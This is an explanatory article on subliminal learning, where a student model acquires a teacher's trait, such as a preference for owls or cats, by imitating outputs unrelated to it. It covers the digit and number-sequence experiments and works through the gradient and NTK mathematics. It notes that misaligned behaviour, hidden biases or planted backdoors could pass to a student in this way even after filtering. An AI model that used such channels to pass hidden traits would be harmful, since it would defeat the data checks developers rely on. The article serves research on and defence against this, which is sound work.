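# When imitation on unrelated data moves a network toward its teacher's full function

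## Imitation training and the transfer of traits through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, one neural network, the student, acquires a trait of another, the teacher, by training on teacher outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. In the best-known case, the teacher is a language model whose system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) tells it to love owls. The teacher writes lists of numbers, and a second copy of the model trains on them. Afterwards, the second copy often names the owl as its favourite animal. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first reported the effect in a July 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They also reproduced the effect in a small image classifier and proved a theorem about a single small training step.

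The effect matters because developers now train many models on text that other models wrote. They can search this text and delete whatever looks wrong, but in these experiments the trait passed to the student even though the researchers had deleted every visible reference to it. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) points out that a student could in this way inherit misaligned behaviour from a dataset that contains no example of it. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) extends the concern to hidden biases and to backdoors deliberately planted in the teacher.

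### Weights, gradients and distillation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. We write it as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input, such as the pixels of an image, and $\theta$ is the list of weights. A classifier returns one score, or logit, for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, lists its slope with respect to each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little and the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance against the slope, over and over:

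$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice, each step computes the loss on a small batch of examples rather than the whole dataset (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*). Adam, a popular variant, also rescales the step separately for each weight.

Distillation is ordinary training with a teacher network's outputs in place of the correct answers. Kitkana and Arora credit the method to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, and say its usual purpose is to transfer most of a strong model's performance to one that takes less computation to run. Because a teacher produces an output for any input, the training inputs can be unrelated to the teacher's task, as they are in both standard experiments on subliminal learning.

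### The digit experiment

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Kitkana and Arora repeated Cloud and colleagues' experiment on a network with 784 inputs (one for each pixel), two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs. Ten of the outputs score the digits 0 to 9, and the other three are auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning.

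1. Draw random starting weights and give the same ones to teacher and student. This is the shared start.
2. Train the teacher for five passes over 50,000 labelled digits, with a loss that takes in only its ten digit outputs.
3. Make 60,000 images of pure noise and compute the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on them.
4. Train the student, which still has its starting weights, to match those three outputs on the noise, again for five passes. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions.
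5. Show the student the 10,000 test digits and take the highest of its ten digit outputs as its answer. No loss has ever scored these outputs in the student.

The students averaged 55.28 per cent over 100 runs with different random draws, and single runs ranged from 26.31 to 76.04 per cent. Guessing would give about 10 per cent.

The auxiliary outputs stand for nothing, but they can carry information about digits because they depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, examined these outputs in a somewhat wider network. While the teacher trains, the hidden layers change, but the weights from the last hidden layer to the auxiliary outputs stay fixed because no loss acts on them. Each auxiliary output is therefore a fixed, random combination of hidden units that digit training has reshaped. Chauhan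 and Shah's student reached 54.3 per cent, against 94.3 for the teacher.

The score depends a good deal on the set-up. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, used a single hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary outputs. Imitating the teacher on noise raised their student's score on digits from 8.37 per cent to 75.16, compared with the teacher's 96.4. When the teacher had started from different weights, the student scored only 9.52. However, Brockers and colleagues did obtain transfer between networks with unrelated hidden layers, provided that the output layers matched and there were enough auxiliary outputs.

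### The number-sequence experiment

In the language-model experiment, the trait is a preference and the imitation data are text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model whose weights are public. The teacher is this model with a system prompt that begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." It receives thousands of requests to continue a sequence of numbers. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the request gives 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more values of at most three digits each, and the reply starts 654, 823, 571. A filter removes every reply containing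 anything except numbers in the requested format.

The researchers then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, without the cat prompt, on the remaining data. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a small dataset. It usually uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the update to each weight matrix to a small rank. Finally, the researchers ask the student about animals.

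In one such run by Li and colleagues, the teacher wrote 15,000 replies, of which 14,853 passed the filter, and the student trained on up to 10,000 of those. The researchers then asked the student ten differently worded questions about animal preference, 200 times each. It named the cat in 91.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 3.1 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the cat prompt, named it in 2.9 per cent, so practice at continuing number sequences does not by itself create a preference for cats.

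Few runs give results that clear. Nief and colleagues asked 50 questions, collected 100 answers to each, and found strong transfer for some animals and none for dolphins. Their score is the share of answers that contain the animal's name, so it misses "wolverine", which a student of a teacher that prefers wolves often answers. Feng and colleagues found that many students reply "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mention the teacher's animal in a short story. They recommend also counting such mentions in everyday answers.

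The number experiment differs from the digit experiment in three ways that affect how far one theory can cover both. First, the digit student matches the teacher's output values (soft labels), whereas the number student sees only the tokens the teacher sampled (hard labels). Second, a language model has no separate auxiliary outputs, since the same output layer produces both numbers and animal names. Third, the prompted teacher has the student's starting weights and differs only in its prompt, so there is no change in the teacher's weights for the student to reproduce. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues also obtained the effect from a teacher that had acquired its trait by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning does change the teacher's weights, so in that case the change can be compared with the change in the student's weights.

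### The Jacobian and the linearized model

A theory of the effect has to connect changes in weights with changes in outputs. The Jacobian, $J(x)$, does this by tabulating the slope of every output with respect to every weight for a given input $x$. It has a row for each output, whereas the gradient describes only one number, the loss. Kitkana and Arora's digit network has 13 outputs and about 270,000 weights, so its Jacobian for a single image has 13 rows and about 270,000 columns.

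If the weights move from their starting values $\theta_0$ by a small amount $\Delta$, the outputs change by roughly the slopes times the movement:

$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\,\Delta.$$

This is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around its starting weights. The right-hand side, with $J(x)$ fixed at its starting value, is called the linearized model. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) stress in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that such a model is linear in the changes to its weights but usually not in its inputs, so it can still compute complicated functions of an image.

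The linearized model becomes inaccurate when the weights change a lot. Suppose a tiny network has output $a \cdot b \cdot x$, with both weights starting at 1 and the input $x$ equal to 1. The slope of the output with respect to each weight is then 1. If each weight rises by 0.01, the linearized model gives 1.02 and the true output is 1.0201. If each rises by 1, the linearized model gives 3 but the true output is 4, because the slopes have doubled and the linearized model still uses their starting values.

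### Direction, arrival and function

The teacher displacement, $\Delta_T$, is the vector from the shared starting weights to the teacher's final weights, and $\Delta_S$ is the corresponding vector for the student. "The student becomes like the teacher" can then mean three things.

One question is whether the student's weights move toward the teacher's. Here, this means that the inner product of $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_T$ is positive, so the two vectors form an acute angle. Cloud and colleagues' theorem covers only the direction of the student's movement, and only for a small step from a shared starting point.

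Arrival is a stronger condition, which requires training to make $\Delta_S$ equal to $\Delta_T$. Function concerns outputs rather than weights. The student matches the teacher's function if it computes what the teacher computes on inputs and outputs that were not used in the imitation. Accuracy on test digits and the share of cat answers both measure function.

The answers can differ even when the network is exactly linear. Suppose a teacher and student start with the same two weights, $u$ and $v$, and the teacher's training raises $u$ by 3 and $v$ by 4. If the imitated output depends only on $u$, imitation raises the student's $u$ by 3 and leaves $v$ unchanged. The student now matches the teacher on that output, and the distance between their weights has fallen from 5 to 4, but further imitation won't reduce it. On another output, equal to $u - v$, the student has moved away from the teacher,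 because the teacher's training lowered that output by 1 and imitation raised it by 3. Any output that depends only on $u$ would match the teacher's exactly, even though the weights still differ.

Kitkana and Arora showed that a student can imitate its teacher without learning to classify digits in the real digit network. At each step, they compared the gradient of the imitation loss with the gradient of the loss on digits. When the two gradients pointed partly the same way, they removed the shared part before updating the student. The student still matched the auxiliary outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell from 55.28 per cent to 10.14 per cent, which is chance. A low imitation loss is therefore not evidence for or against the transfer of the trait.

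To predict function one needs to know how training on one input changes the output on another. Suppose that the student's output on a noise image $x'$ misses the teacher's by an error $e$. With a squared loss, one step of gradient descent moves the weights by $-\eta\,J(x')^{\top}e$. Multiplying by the Jacobian at a different input $x$ gives the change in output there:

$$\text{change in } f(x) \approx -\eta\,J(x)\,J(x')^{\top} e.$$

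The product $J(x)J(x')^{\top}$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its entries are inner products between output gradients, and they are large where two outputs depend on the same weights in similar ways. In the digit experiment, the relevant part of the kernel links the auxiliary outputs on noise to the digit outputs on digits. If this part were zero, a small imitation step would not change the student's digit scores. Li and colleagues base their account on it because, they argue, the distance between two sets of weights does not show how training one output alters another.

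### The lazy regime and feature learning

This arithmetic uses slopes taken at one point, but slopes change as the weights move. For any smooth network, training at first follows nearly the same path as training of the linearized model. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) used the term lazy training for the less expected case where the two paths stay close until training stops. The loss then falls substantially while the Jacobian hardly changes. This can happen in networks with very wide layers, because with so many weights each needs to move only a little. It can also happen when the network's output is multiplied by a large constant, if the output starts near zero. In the lazy regime the kernel is fixed from the start, and for a squared loss Lee and colleagues could write a formula for the whole course of training.

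In feature learning, by contrast, the hidden layers change how they represent the inputs during training, and the Jacobian and the kernel change with them. According to Lavie and colleagues, the kernel then adapts to the function the network has to learn, which can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the lazy picture cannot be central to deep learning, because under a frozen kernel nothing that happens inside the network during training influences the result.

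Practical networks can be more or less lazy. Lee and colleagues found close agreement between real and linearized training in several finite networks, including a wide residual network, a standard design for images. Chizat and colleagues found that common image networks performed worse when pushed into the lazy regime, and Lavie and colleagues judge that networks in use often operate far from it. We should not assume that the small digit networks are lazy either. In Chauhan and Shah's teacher, the first layer's weights moved by 41 per cent of their original size at a learning rate at which the student still acquired the trait.

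## Why one small imitation step points toward the teacher

A network's slopes change as its weights move, but a student about to take its first imitation step has not moved yet, so the Jacobian at the starting weights describes it exactly. Cloud and colleagues' theorem covers this first step. It makes three assumptions:

- Teacher and student start from the same weights, $\theta_0$.
- The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent on its own loss, which brings it to $\theta_0+\Delta_T$.
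- The student takes one small step of gradient descent, $\Delta_S$, on the imitation loss.

The inner product of $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_T$ therefore cannot be negative, whatever the imitation inputs are, though it can be zero. Brockers and colleagues restate the theorem, derive it for the digit network, and argue that the inner product is almost never zero when the inputs are random noise.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, read the theorem as applying only near the shared start. The student takes each later step from different weights, with different slopes, so the theorem does not guarantee that those steps also point toward the teacher. The derivation by Brockers and colleagues covers only the beginning of training, although they at one point paraphrase the theorem as if every step brought the student closer. The shared start is sufficient but not necessary, since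 *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between language models with different starting weights and even different architectures.

### The proof for squared error

Let $f(\theta)$ be the vector of all imitated outputs on all imitation inputs, and let $J$ be its Jacobian at $\theta_0$. The loss is half the squared distance between the student's vector and the teacher's.

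1. Before imitation begins, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by the gap $g = f(\theta_0+\Delta_T)-f(\theta_0)$.
2. One step of gradient descent turns this gap into a change of weights, $\Delta_S=\eta J^\top g$.
3. The teacher has moved only a little from weights that the student still has, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives $g\approx J\Delta_T$.
4. The student's step is therefore $\Delta_S\approx\eta J^\top J\Delta_T$, and its inner product with the teacher displacement is

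$$\Delta_T^\top\Delta_S\approx\eta\,\Delta_T^\top J^\top J\,\Delta_T=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0.$$

Each entry of the vector $J\Delta_T$ is the amount, to first order, by which the teacher's training changed one imitated output on one input. The inner product is the sum of the squares of these changes, so an input on which nothing changed adds zero, and no input can subtract anything. Noise images can therefore work, because the proof doesn't depend on what the inputs depict. Brockers and colleagues point out that even a single auxiliary output gives a step toward the teacher.

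The fourth line relies on the shared start. One copy of $J$ describes how the teacher's movement changed its outputs, and the other describes how the student's weights respond to an error. Their product forms a square only because the two copies are equal. If the student had a different Jacobian $J_S$, the inner product would be $\eta\,(J_S\Delta_T)^\top(J\Delta_T)$, which can have either sign. Brockers and colleagues derive such a case by adding random noise to the student's auxiliary output weights, and find that enough noise can make the inner product zero or negative.

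The two steps have to be small for different reasons. A small teacher step keeps the gap $g$ close to $J\Delta_T$. Without the approximation, the inner product is $\eta\,(J\Delta_T)^\top g$, and for a large displacement the real gap may look quite unlike the linear prediction. The student's step size has no influence on the sign, since $\eta$ only stretches or shrinks the step. It does decide whether the student ends up nearer to the teacher. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, write the change in squared distance as

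$$\|\Delta_S-\Delta_T\|^2-\|\Delta_T\|^2=\|\Delta_S\|^2-2\,\Delta_S^\top\Delta_T.$$

Halving the step cuts the first term on the right to a quarter but the second only to a half. So if the inner product is positive, a short enough step always reduces the distance, while a long one can overshoot.

### A network with two weights

Suppose a network has weights $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0. The imitated output is $a+b$, so $J=(1,1)$. Training moved the teacher's weights by $\Delta_T=(3,-1)$, so its imitated output is now 2, while the student's is still 0.

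The student's output is 2 below the teacher's. The output has slope 1 in both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally, in the direction $J^\top J\Delta_T=(2,2)$. With a step size of 0.25, the student moves to $(0.5,0.5)$.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $a+b$ | Squared distance to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Student after one step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Teacher | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

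The inner product of the two displacements is $0.5\cdot3+0.5\cdot(-1)=1$, which equals $\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2=0.25\cdot 4$, as the proof requires. The squared distance from student to teacher changes by $0.5-2\cdot1=-1.5$. With a step size above 1, the student would overshoot and end up farther from the teacher than it started.

But the student moved $b$ in the wrong direction, raising it by 0.5 when the teacher had lowered it by 1, because the sum $a+b$ does not determine how the teacher divided the change between the two weights. If $b$ is also an output of the network, the gap between student and teacher on that output has grown from 1 to 1.5.

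With the same numbers but a different Jacobian, the theorem fails. Suppose the student's imitated output depends on its weights as $b-a$. The gap of 2 then moves the student to $(-0.5,0.5)$, whose inner product with $(3,-1)$ is −2.

### When the inner product is zero

The squared length $\|J\Delta_T\|^2$ is zero only if the teacher's displacement leaves every imitated output unchanged to first order. In the two-weight network, this happens when the teacher moves to $(1,-1)$. The sum stays at 0, so the imitation loss is already 0 and the student does not move. In a network that is not exactly linear, a small gap may remain even though $J\Delta_T=0$. The student will then take a small step, but that step is exactly perpendicular to the teacher's because $\eta\,(J\Delta_T)^\top g=0$.

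Zhang and Chen describe such displacements as lying in the null space of $J$, the set of weight changes that leave the imitated outputs unchanged to first order. A network with more weights than imitation constraints always has a null space. But the inner product is zero only if all of $\Delta_T$ lies in that space, so Brockers and colleagues treat this case as an exception. In practice, a tiny positive inner product is a more serious possibility than one that is exactly zero.

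### Probabilities and sampled tokens

Many imitation experiments use KL divergence or cross-entropy instead of squared error. KL divergence and cross-entropy have the same gradient because they differ only by a term that does not depend on the student. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) work out the first step for a language model in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. In their set-up, the teacher's trait is a vector added to the model's internal activations, and the student learns its own vector. The algebra is the same with weights in place of these vectors.

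Let $p$ be the student's starting probabilities for the next token, and let $v=J\Delta_T$ be the first-order changes that the teacher's displacement makes in the logits. The teacher's probabilities then differ from the student's by about $(\mathrm{Diag}(p)-pp^\top)\,v$, where $\mathrm{Diag}(p)$ is the matrix with $p$ on its diagonal. The student's step becomes

$$\Delta_S\approx\eta\,J^\top\big(\mathrm{Diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J\,\Delta_T=\eta F\Delta_T.$$

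The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small movement in each direction alters the model's output probabilities. The inner product with $\Delta_T$ is now

$$\Delta_T^\top\Delta_S\approx\eta\Big(\sum_k p_k v_k^2-\Big(\sum_k p_k v_k\Big)^2\Big).$$

The bracket is the variance of the logit changes when we draw tokens with the student's probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem still holds. The variance is zero when the teacher's displacement raises every logit by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

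This version also weights the outputs according to their probability. If the displacement raises one token's logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a token with probability 0.5 and about 0.001 for a token with probability 0.001. A change that affects only tokens the student rarely writes therefore contributes very little to the student's first step.

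Hard labels, as in the number-sequence experiment, add sampling noise. Chen and colleagues show that this noise averages to zero, because the expected value of a sampled token, written as a vector with a single 1, is the teacher's probability vector. So with hard labels the guarantee applies only to the average step, and the step from any one batch can point away from the teacher.

Their formula for the noise lets us estimate how often a step points away from the teacher. Let $s=\Delta_T^\top F\Delta_T$ and suppose the batch has $N$ independent tokens. The inner product then has mean $\eta s$ and standard deviation about $\eta\sqrt{s/N}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is about $\sqrt{Ns}$. If $s$ is 0.001, a batch of 1,000 tokens has as much noise as signal, and the step points the wrong way about one time in six. With 100,000 tokens, the signal is ten times the noise.

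### What happens to the teacher's loss

A positive inner product is a fact about weights. The theorem's second assumption, that the teacher took a single gradient step, turns it into a fact about behaviour. If $\Delta_T=-\eta_T\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$, where $L_T$ is the loss on which the teacher trained, then the student's step changes that loss by

$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0)^\top\Delta_S=-\frac{1}{\eta_T}\Delta_T^\top\Delta_S\approx-\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\|J\Delta_T\|^2\le 0.$$

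To first order, imitating the teacher cannot make the student worse at the teacher's task, even though the student never sees an example of that task. In the digit experiment, this would mean that a first imitation step on noise either lowers the loss on the teacher's labelled digits or leaves it unchanged.

In the two-weight network, suppose the teacher's loss is $\tfrac12(a-3)^2+\tfrac12(b+1)^2$. Its gradient at the start is $(-3,1)$, so one step of size 1 takes the teacher to $(3,-1)$. By a first-order estimate, the student's step to $(0.5,0.5)$ lowers this loss by 1. The actual drop is 0.75, from 5 to 4.25. The part that depends on $a$ falls by 1.375, while the part that depends on $b$ rises by 0.625. The guarantee covers the total loss but not each part of it, so a student could improve on digits overall while getting worse at sevens.

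Li and colleagues prove a sharper result for a teacher that took its one step on a single image. The student's digit scores for that image change in a direction that does not raise the loss on it. When the teacher trains on many images, the updates from the other images interfere, so the guarantee no longer holds for each individual image.

A real teacher takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the guarantee for the total loss then no longer holds either. Let the teacher's loss be $\tfrac12(a-3)^2+\tfrac52(b+1)^2$, so that errors in $b$ count five times as much as errors in $a$. If the teacher trains until the loss reaches 0, its displacement is again $(3,-1)$. The gap between student and teacher is the same as before, so the student takes the same step to $(0.5,0.5)$. Its squared distance to the teacher still falls from 10 to 8.5, but its loss on the teacher's task rises from 7 to 8.75.

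The sum of many gradients, each taken at a different point, need not be parallel to the gradient at the start. Li and colleagues therefore split the student's change in digit scores into one part that keeps the form that guarantees improvement and others that come from the drift of the Jacobian and from interference between images. They argue that these other parts behave like noise with an average of zero and cancel over a long run. This assumption is plausible but unproven, and the two-weight example violates it. In its favour, the imitation updates in their digit network did point along the task's descent direction throughout training, though noisily and weakly.

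### Other outputs

The teacher's loss is only one of the things that a student's step can change. For any other behaviour, it helps to split the step into a part along the teacher displacement and a remainder perpendicular to it, as Hatami and colleagues do:

$$\Delta_S=\alpha\Delta_T+r,\qquad r^\top\Delta_T=0.$$

The theorem guarantees that $\alpha$ is not negative, but it does not constrain $r$. In the two-weight network, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the part of the step along the teacher displacement is $(0.3,-0.1)$ and the remainder $r$ is $(0.2,0.6)$. The first part lowers $b$ by 0.1 and the remainder raises it by 0.6, so $b$ rises by 0.5, whereas the teacher's training would lower it.

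This problem doesn't arise for the single-step teacher because the gradient of its loss is parallel to $\Delta_T$, so the remainder $r$ has no first-order effect on that loss. The gradient of any other output usually has some component along $r$. Whether the student acquires a trait then depends on the balance between $r$ and the part of its step along $\Delta_T$, which has to be measured for each trait.

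Hatami and colleagues use the part along $\Delta_T$ to explain why a student might pick up more from a teacher than the trait itself. Their teachers were models that process both images and text, fine-tuned to prefer pictures of a particular animal. The teachers counted geometric shapes and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count, and fresh students trained on those numbers. The students chose the preferred animal more often than control students did, by up to about 10 percentage points. Their explanations were also worded more like the teacher's than the control students' were, even when teacher, student and control all picked the same image. A shared direction in weight space would produce both effects, though the researchers did not measure $\alpha$ or $r$.

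Zhang and Chen found cases where the student picks up almost none of the teacher's trait. They trained a network on images of digits and clothing, then made a teacher by continuing the training with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the same weights the teacher had started from, and learned to match only the teacher's ten digit scores on digit images. Zhang and Chen counted how often each model confused trousers and sandals. The student's rate was 0.41 of the teacher's in a narrow ordinary network, almost zero in two small convolutional networks (a standard design for images), and 0.95 of the teacher's in a simulated quantum circuit. The theorem applies equally to all these architectures, because every student shared its teacher's starting weights. These results come from full training runs, not single steps, but they suggest that a shared start doesn't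 reliably predict whether a given trait will transfer.

### The size of the effect

One objection is that the theorem establishes only the sign of the inner product, so a value of one billionth satisfies it as well as a value of 1. Chauhan (2025), in *The Owl Was Never in the Data*, makes the related complaint that the theorem requires "sufficiently small" steps without giving a number.

The proof goes further than the theorem's conclusion by showing that the inner product is approximately $\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2$, where $J\Delta_T$ is approximately the gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's before imitation begins. For squared error, the inner product is therefore about $2\eta$ times the starting imitation loss, so anyone who can query both models can estimate it without access to the teacher's weights. In the two-weight network, the starting loss is 2 and the step size is 0.25,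 which gives the correct value of 1.

How far the student gets also depends on the length of the teacher displacement. The ratio $\alpha=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2/\|\Delta_T\|^2$ is the fraction of that length that one step covers in the teacher's direction, which is a tenth in the example. The cosine of the angle between the two steps is the fraction of the student's movement that is in the teacher's direction. It is 0.45 in the example, and we should expect a much lower value in a large network. Suppose that $\Delta_T$ has equal components in 100 perpendicular directions, and that $J^\top J$ multiplies one of them by 100 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The student's step then points mostly along the one direction that strongly affects the imitated outputs, and the cosine is only 0.20.

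Chen and colleagues observed this distortion in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, two language models with public weights. At the first step, training on sampled tokens and training on full probabilities gave almost the same direction, and both aligned poorly with the teacher's vector. Label noise could not have caused the poor alignment, since full probabilities have none. When they partly undid the multiplication by $F$, the alignment improved for all five animals they tested. They used the teacher's vector to choose the strength of this correction, so the result supports their explanation of the poor alignment but does not give a way to recover an unknown trait. Repeated imitation steps gradually undo the same distortion.

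Throughout the digit network's training, Kitkana and Arora measured the cosine between the gradient of the imitation loss and the gradient of the loss on digits, the alignment that bears most directly on the trait. The cosine averaged 0.0075 and was positive on 78 per cent of steps. That average is around four times the typical magnitude of the cosine between two random directions in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights, which is about 0.002. The comparison is rough because real gradients are not spread evenly over all directions, and because a student trained with Adam does not move exactly along the gradient.

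The overlap is small, but accuracy fell to chance when Kitkana and Arora removed it. The student takes about 300 steps, and most of them have a small component in the right direction.

The evidence for language models is weaker. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares the average gradient on numbers from a cat-loving teacher with the average gradient on ordinary numbers, using 1,024 prompts of each kind. The difference between the two averages has only a weak component along the activation direction that corresponds to the teacher's trait.

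## What imitation recovers when the network behaves linearly

A student trains for hundreds of steps, and in a real network each step changes the Jacobian that the next one uses, so no general formula gives the point where training ends. In the linearized model, the Jacobian keeps its starting value, so we can calculate that point. The student recovers only the part of the teacher displacement that affects the imitated outputs.

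### The end point of training

As before, $J$ is the Jacobian of all imitated outputs on all imitation inputs at the shared starting weights. Suppose that teacher and student both follow the linearized model, so the teacher's training changed the imitated outputs by exactly $J\Delta_T$. If the student has moved by $\Delta_k$ after $k$ steps, the remaining gap in outputs is $J(\Delta_T-\Delta_k)$. With a squared loss, the next step is

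$$\Delta_{k+1}=\Delta_k+\eta J^\top J(\Delta_T-\Delta_k).$$

Subtracting both sides from $\Delta_T$ gives

$$\Delta_T-\Delta_{k+1}=(I-\eta J^\top J)(\Delta_T-\Delta_k).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the remaining difference in weights by the same matrix, $I-\eta J^\top J$. The matrix $J^\top J$ has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that it scales without turning. Each step multiplies the part of the difference along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$.

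- If $\lambda_i$ is positive, movement in this direction changes some imitated output. The difference shrinks to zero, provided that $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. After $k$ steps, the student has covered a fraction $1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^k$ of the teacher's movement.
- If $\lambda_i$ is zero, movement in this direction changes no imitated output, and the student never moves along it.

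The directions with positive eigenvalues span the row space of $J$, which contains every combination of the imitated outputs' gradients. So the student ends at

$$\Delta_S=P\Delta_T,$$

where $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the row space. Of all the points in that space, this is the closest to the teacher displacement. Below the limit on $\eta$, no step takes the student farther from the teacher's weights, so in the linearized model the guarantee for one small step extends to the whole run. The cosine between the two displacements ends at $\|P\Delta_T\|/\|\Delta_T\|$.

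The rates can differ greatly. In the earlier example with 100 perpendicular directions, one had eigenvalue 100 and the other 99 had eigenvalue 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, a single step recovers all of the teacher's movement in the strong direction but only 1 per cent in each weak one, and the cosine is 0.20. After 100 steps the student has recovered 63 per cent of the movement in each weak direction, and the cosine is above 0.99. Recovering 99 per cent takes about 460 steps. A student that stops early has mostly learned the directions that most affect the imitated outputs.

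In the two-weight network, where the imitated output is $a+b$, the matrix $J^\top J$ has eigenvalue 2 along $(1,1)$ and eigenvalue 0 along $(1,-1)$. The teacher displacement splits accordingly:

$$(3,-1)=(1,1)+(2,-2).$$

With a step size of 0.25, each step halves the remaining gap. The student moves from $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(0.75,0.75)$, then to $(0.875,0.875)$, and approaches $(1,1)$. Its imitated output is then 2, the same as the teacher's, but the squared distance between their weights has fallen only from 10 to 8. The remaining difference, $(2,-2)$, raises one weight as much as it lowers the other, so it does not change their sum.

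Imitating a second output can supply the missing information. If the student also copies $a+2b$, which is 1 in the teacher, only the weights $(3,-1)$ fit both values. Copying $a+1.1b$ instead also determines the weights, but it nearly duplicates the first output. The smaller eigenvalue is then about 0.0024, and at a step size of 0.25 the student needs around 1,170 steps to halve its difference from the teacher in that eigenvalue's direction, so the extra output would hardly help in a run of a few hundred steps.

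### The output on a new input

The same result has a form that refers only to outputs. If no imitated output duplicates a combination of the others, the student's final displacement is $J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's before imitation. The matrix $K=JJ^\top$ is the neural tangent kernel among the imitated outputs. Multiplying the displacement by the Jacobian at a new input $x$ gives the student's output there:

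$$f_S(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)\,K^{-1}g,\qquad K(x,X)=J(x)J^\top.$$

Here $X$ is the set of imitation inputs and $f_0$ is the network at its starting weights. If $X$ contains duplicates, $K$ has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place. For a student that stops at time $t$, Lee and colleagues insert the factor $I-e^{-\eta Kt}$ between $K^{-1}$ and $g$. The rates are the same as before because $K$ and $J^\top J$ have the same positive eigenvalues.

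The product $K(x,X)K^{-1}$, studied in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), depends on the starting weights and the inputs but not on the teacher. The teacher enters only through $g$. The starting weights and the teacher's answers are therefore enough to predict a lazy student's output on any input, without training the student or knowing the teacher's weights. The prediction holds even if the teacher has moved too far for a linear approximation to describe it, because $g$ is the actual gap rather than a linear estimate of it. In that case, however, the student's displacement is no longer the projection of the teacher's.

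If the new output in the two-weight network is the weight $b$, its kernel value with $a+b$ is 1. Since $K$ is 2 and $g$ is 2, the formula gives a change of $1\cdot\tfrac12\cdot2=1$. The student's final value of $b$ is therefore 1, while the teacher's is −1.

When both networks behave linearly, the teacher's output at $x$ minus the student's is $J(x)(I-P)\Delta_T$. The student recovers the teacher's function if this difference is zero for every input and output of interest, even if the weights still differ. Recovery is guaranteed for every possible teacher only if each row of $J(x)$ is a linear combination of the rows of $J$, so that any weight change that affects the output at $x$ also affects an imitated output.

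Kitkana and Arora's digit network does not meet this stricter condition. Its student copied three auxiliary outputs on 60,000 noise images. Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the KL divergence, so each image gives only two constraints, or 120,000 in total. The network has about 270,000 weights, so at least 150,000 directions in weight space are unconstrained. More noise images would reduce that number, but no auxiliary output depends on the 2,570 weights that connect the last hidden layer to the digit outputs. Training changed these weights in the teacher, but they keep their starting values in the student. A linear student could still classify most digits correctly, because accuracy depends only on which score is highest.

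### Earlier results on distillation

Phuong and Lampert (2019) proved the projection result for linear binary classifiers in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, before the work on subliminal learning. Their student starts with all weights at zero and trains on the teacher's probabilities for $n$ inputs, each a list of $d$ numbers. If $n$ is at least $d$, the student almost surely ends with exactly the teacher's weights. If $n$ is smaller, it ends with the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the inputs, because every gradient lies in that span. Phuong and Lampert used cross-entropy instead of squared error, which changes the path but not the end point, since the teacher's probabilities determine its logits. They also proved an approximate version for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity between them.

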